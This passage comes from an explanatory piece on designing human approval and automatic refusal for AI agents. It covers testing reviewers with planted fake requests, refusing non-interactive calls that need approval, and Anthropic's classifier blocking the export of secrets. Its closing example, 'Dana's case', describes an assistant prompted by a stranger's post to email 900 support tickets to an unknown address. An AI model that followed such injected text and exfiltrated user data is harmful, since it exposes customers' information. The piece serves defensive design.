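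*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends choosing reviewers with relevant expertise and removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. It also suggests planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. The helpdesk could test its workers with a harmless fake export request and, if most of them approve it, replace the approval prompt with a fixed rule.

### When to refuse without asking

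The system should refuse an action automatically when no available approver has the authority to allow it, or when the operator can't think of a legitimate case worth the risk. Anthropic lists sending code or secrets outside the user's environment among the actions its classifier should never approve. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

The host should also refuse when nobody is there to answer, as in an overnight job. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, when Claude Code runs non-interactively, it refuses calls that need approval unless a rule or program set up beforehand allows them.

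Dana's case belongs in this group. A support worker rarely needs an assistant to email 900 tickets to an unknown address right after reading a stranger's post, so the host can refuse the action without showing her an approval prompt, even the better one. It can show her what it blocked and finish answering her question, and she can still send such a file by hand.
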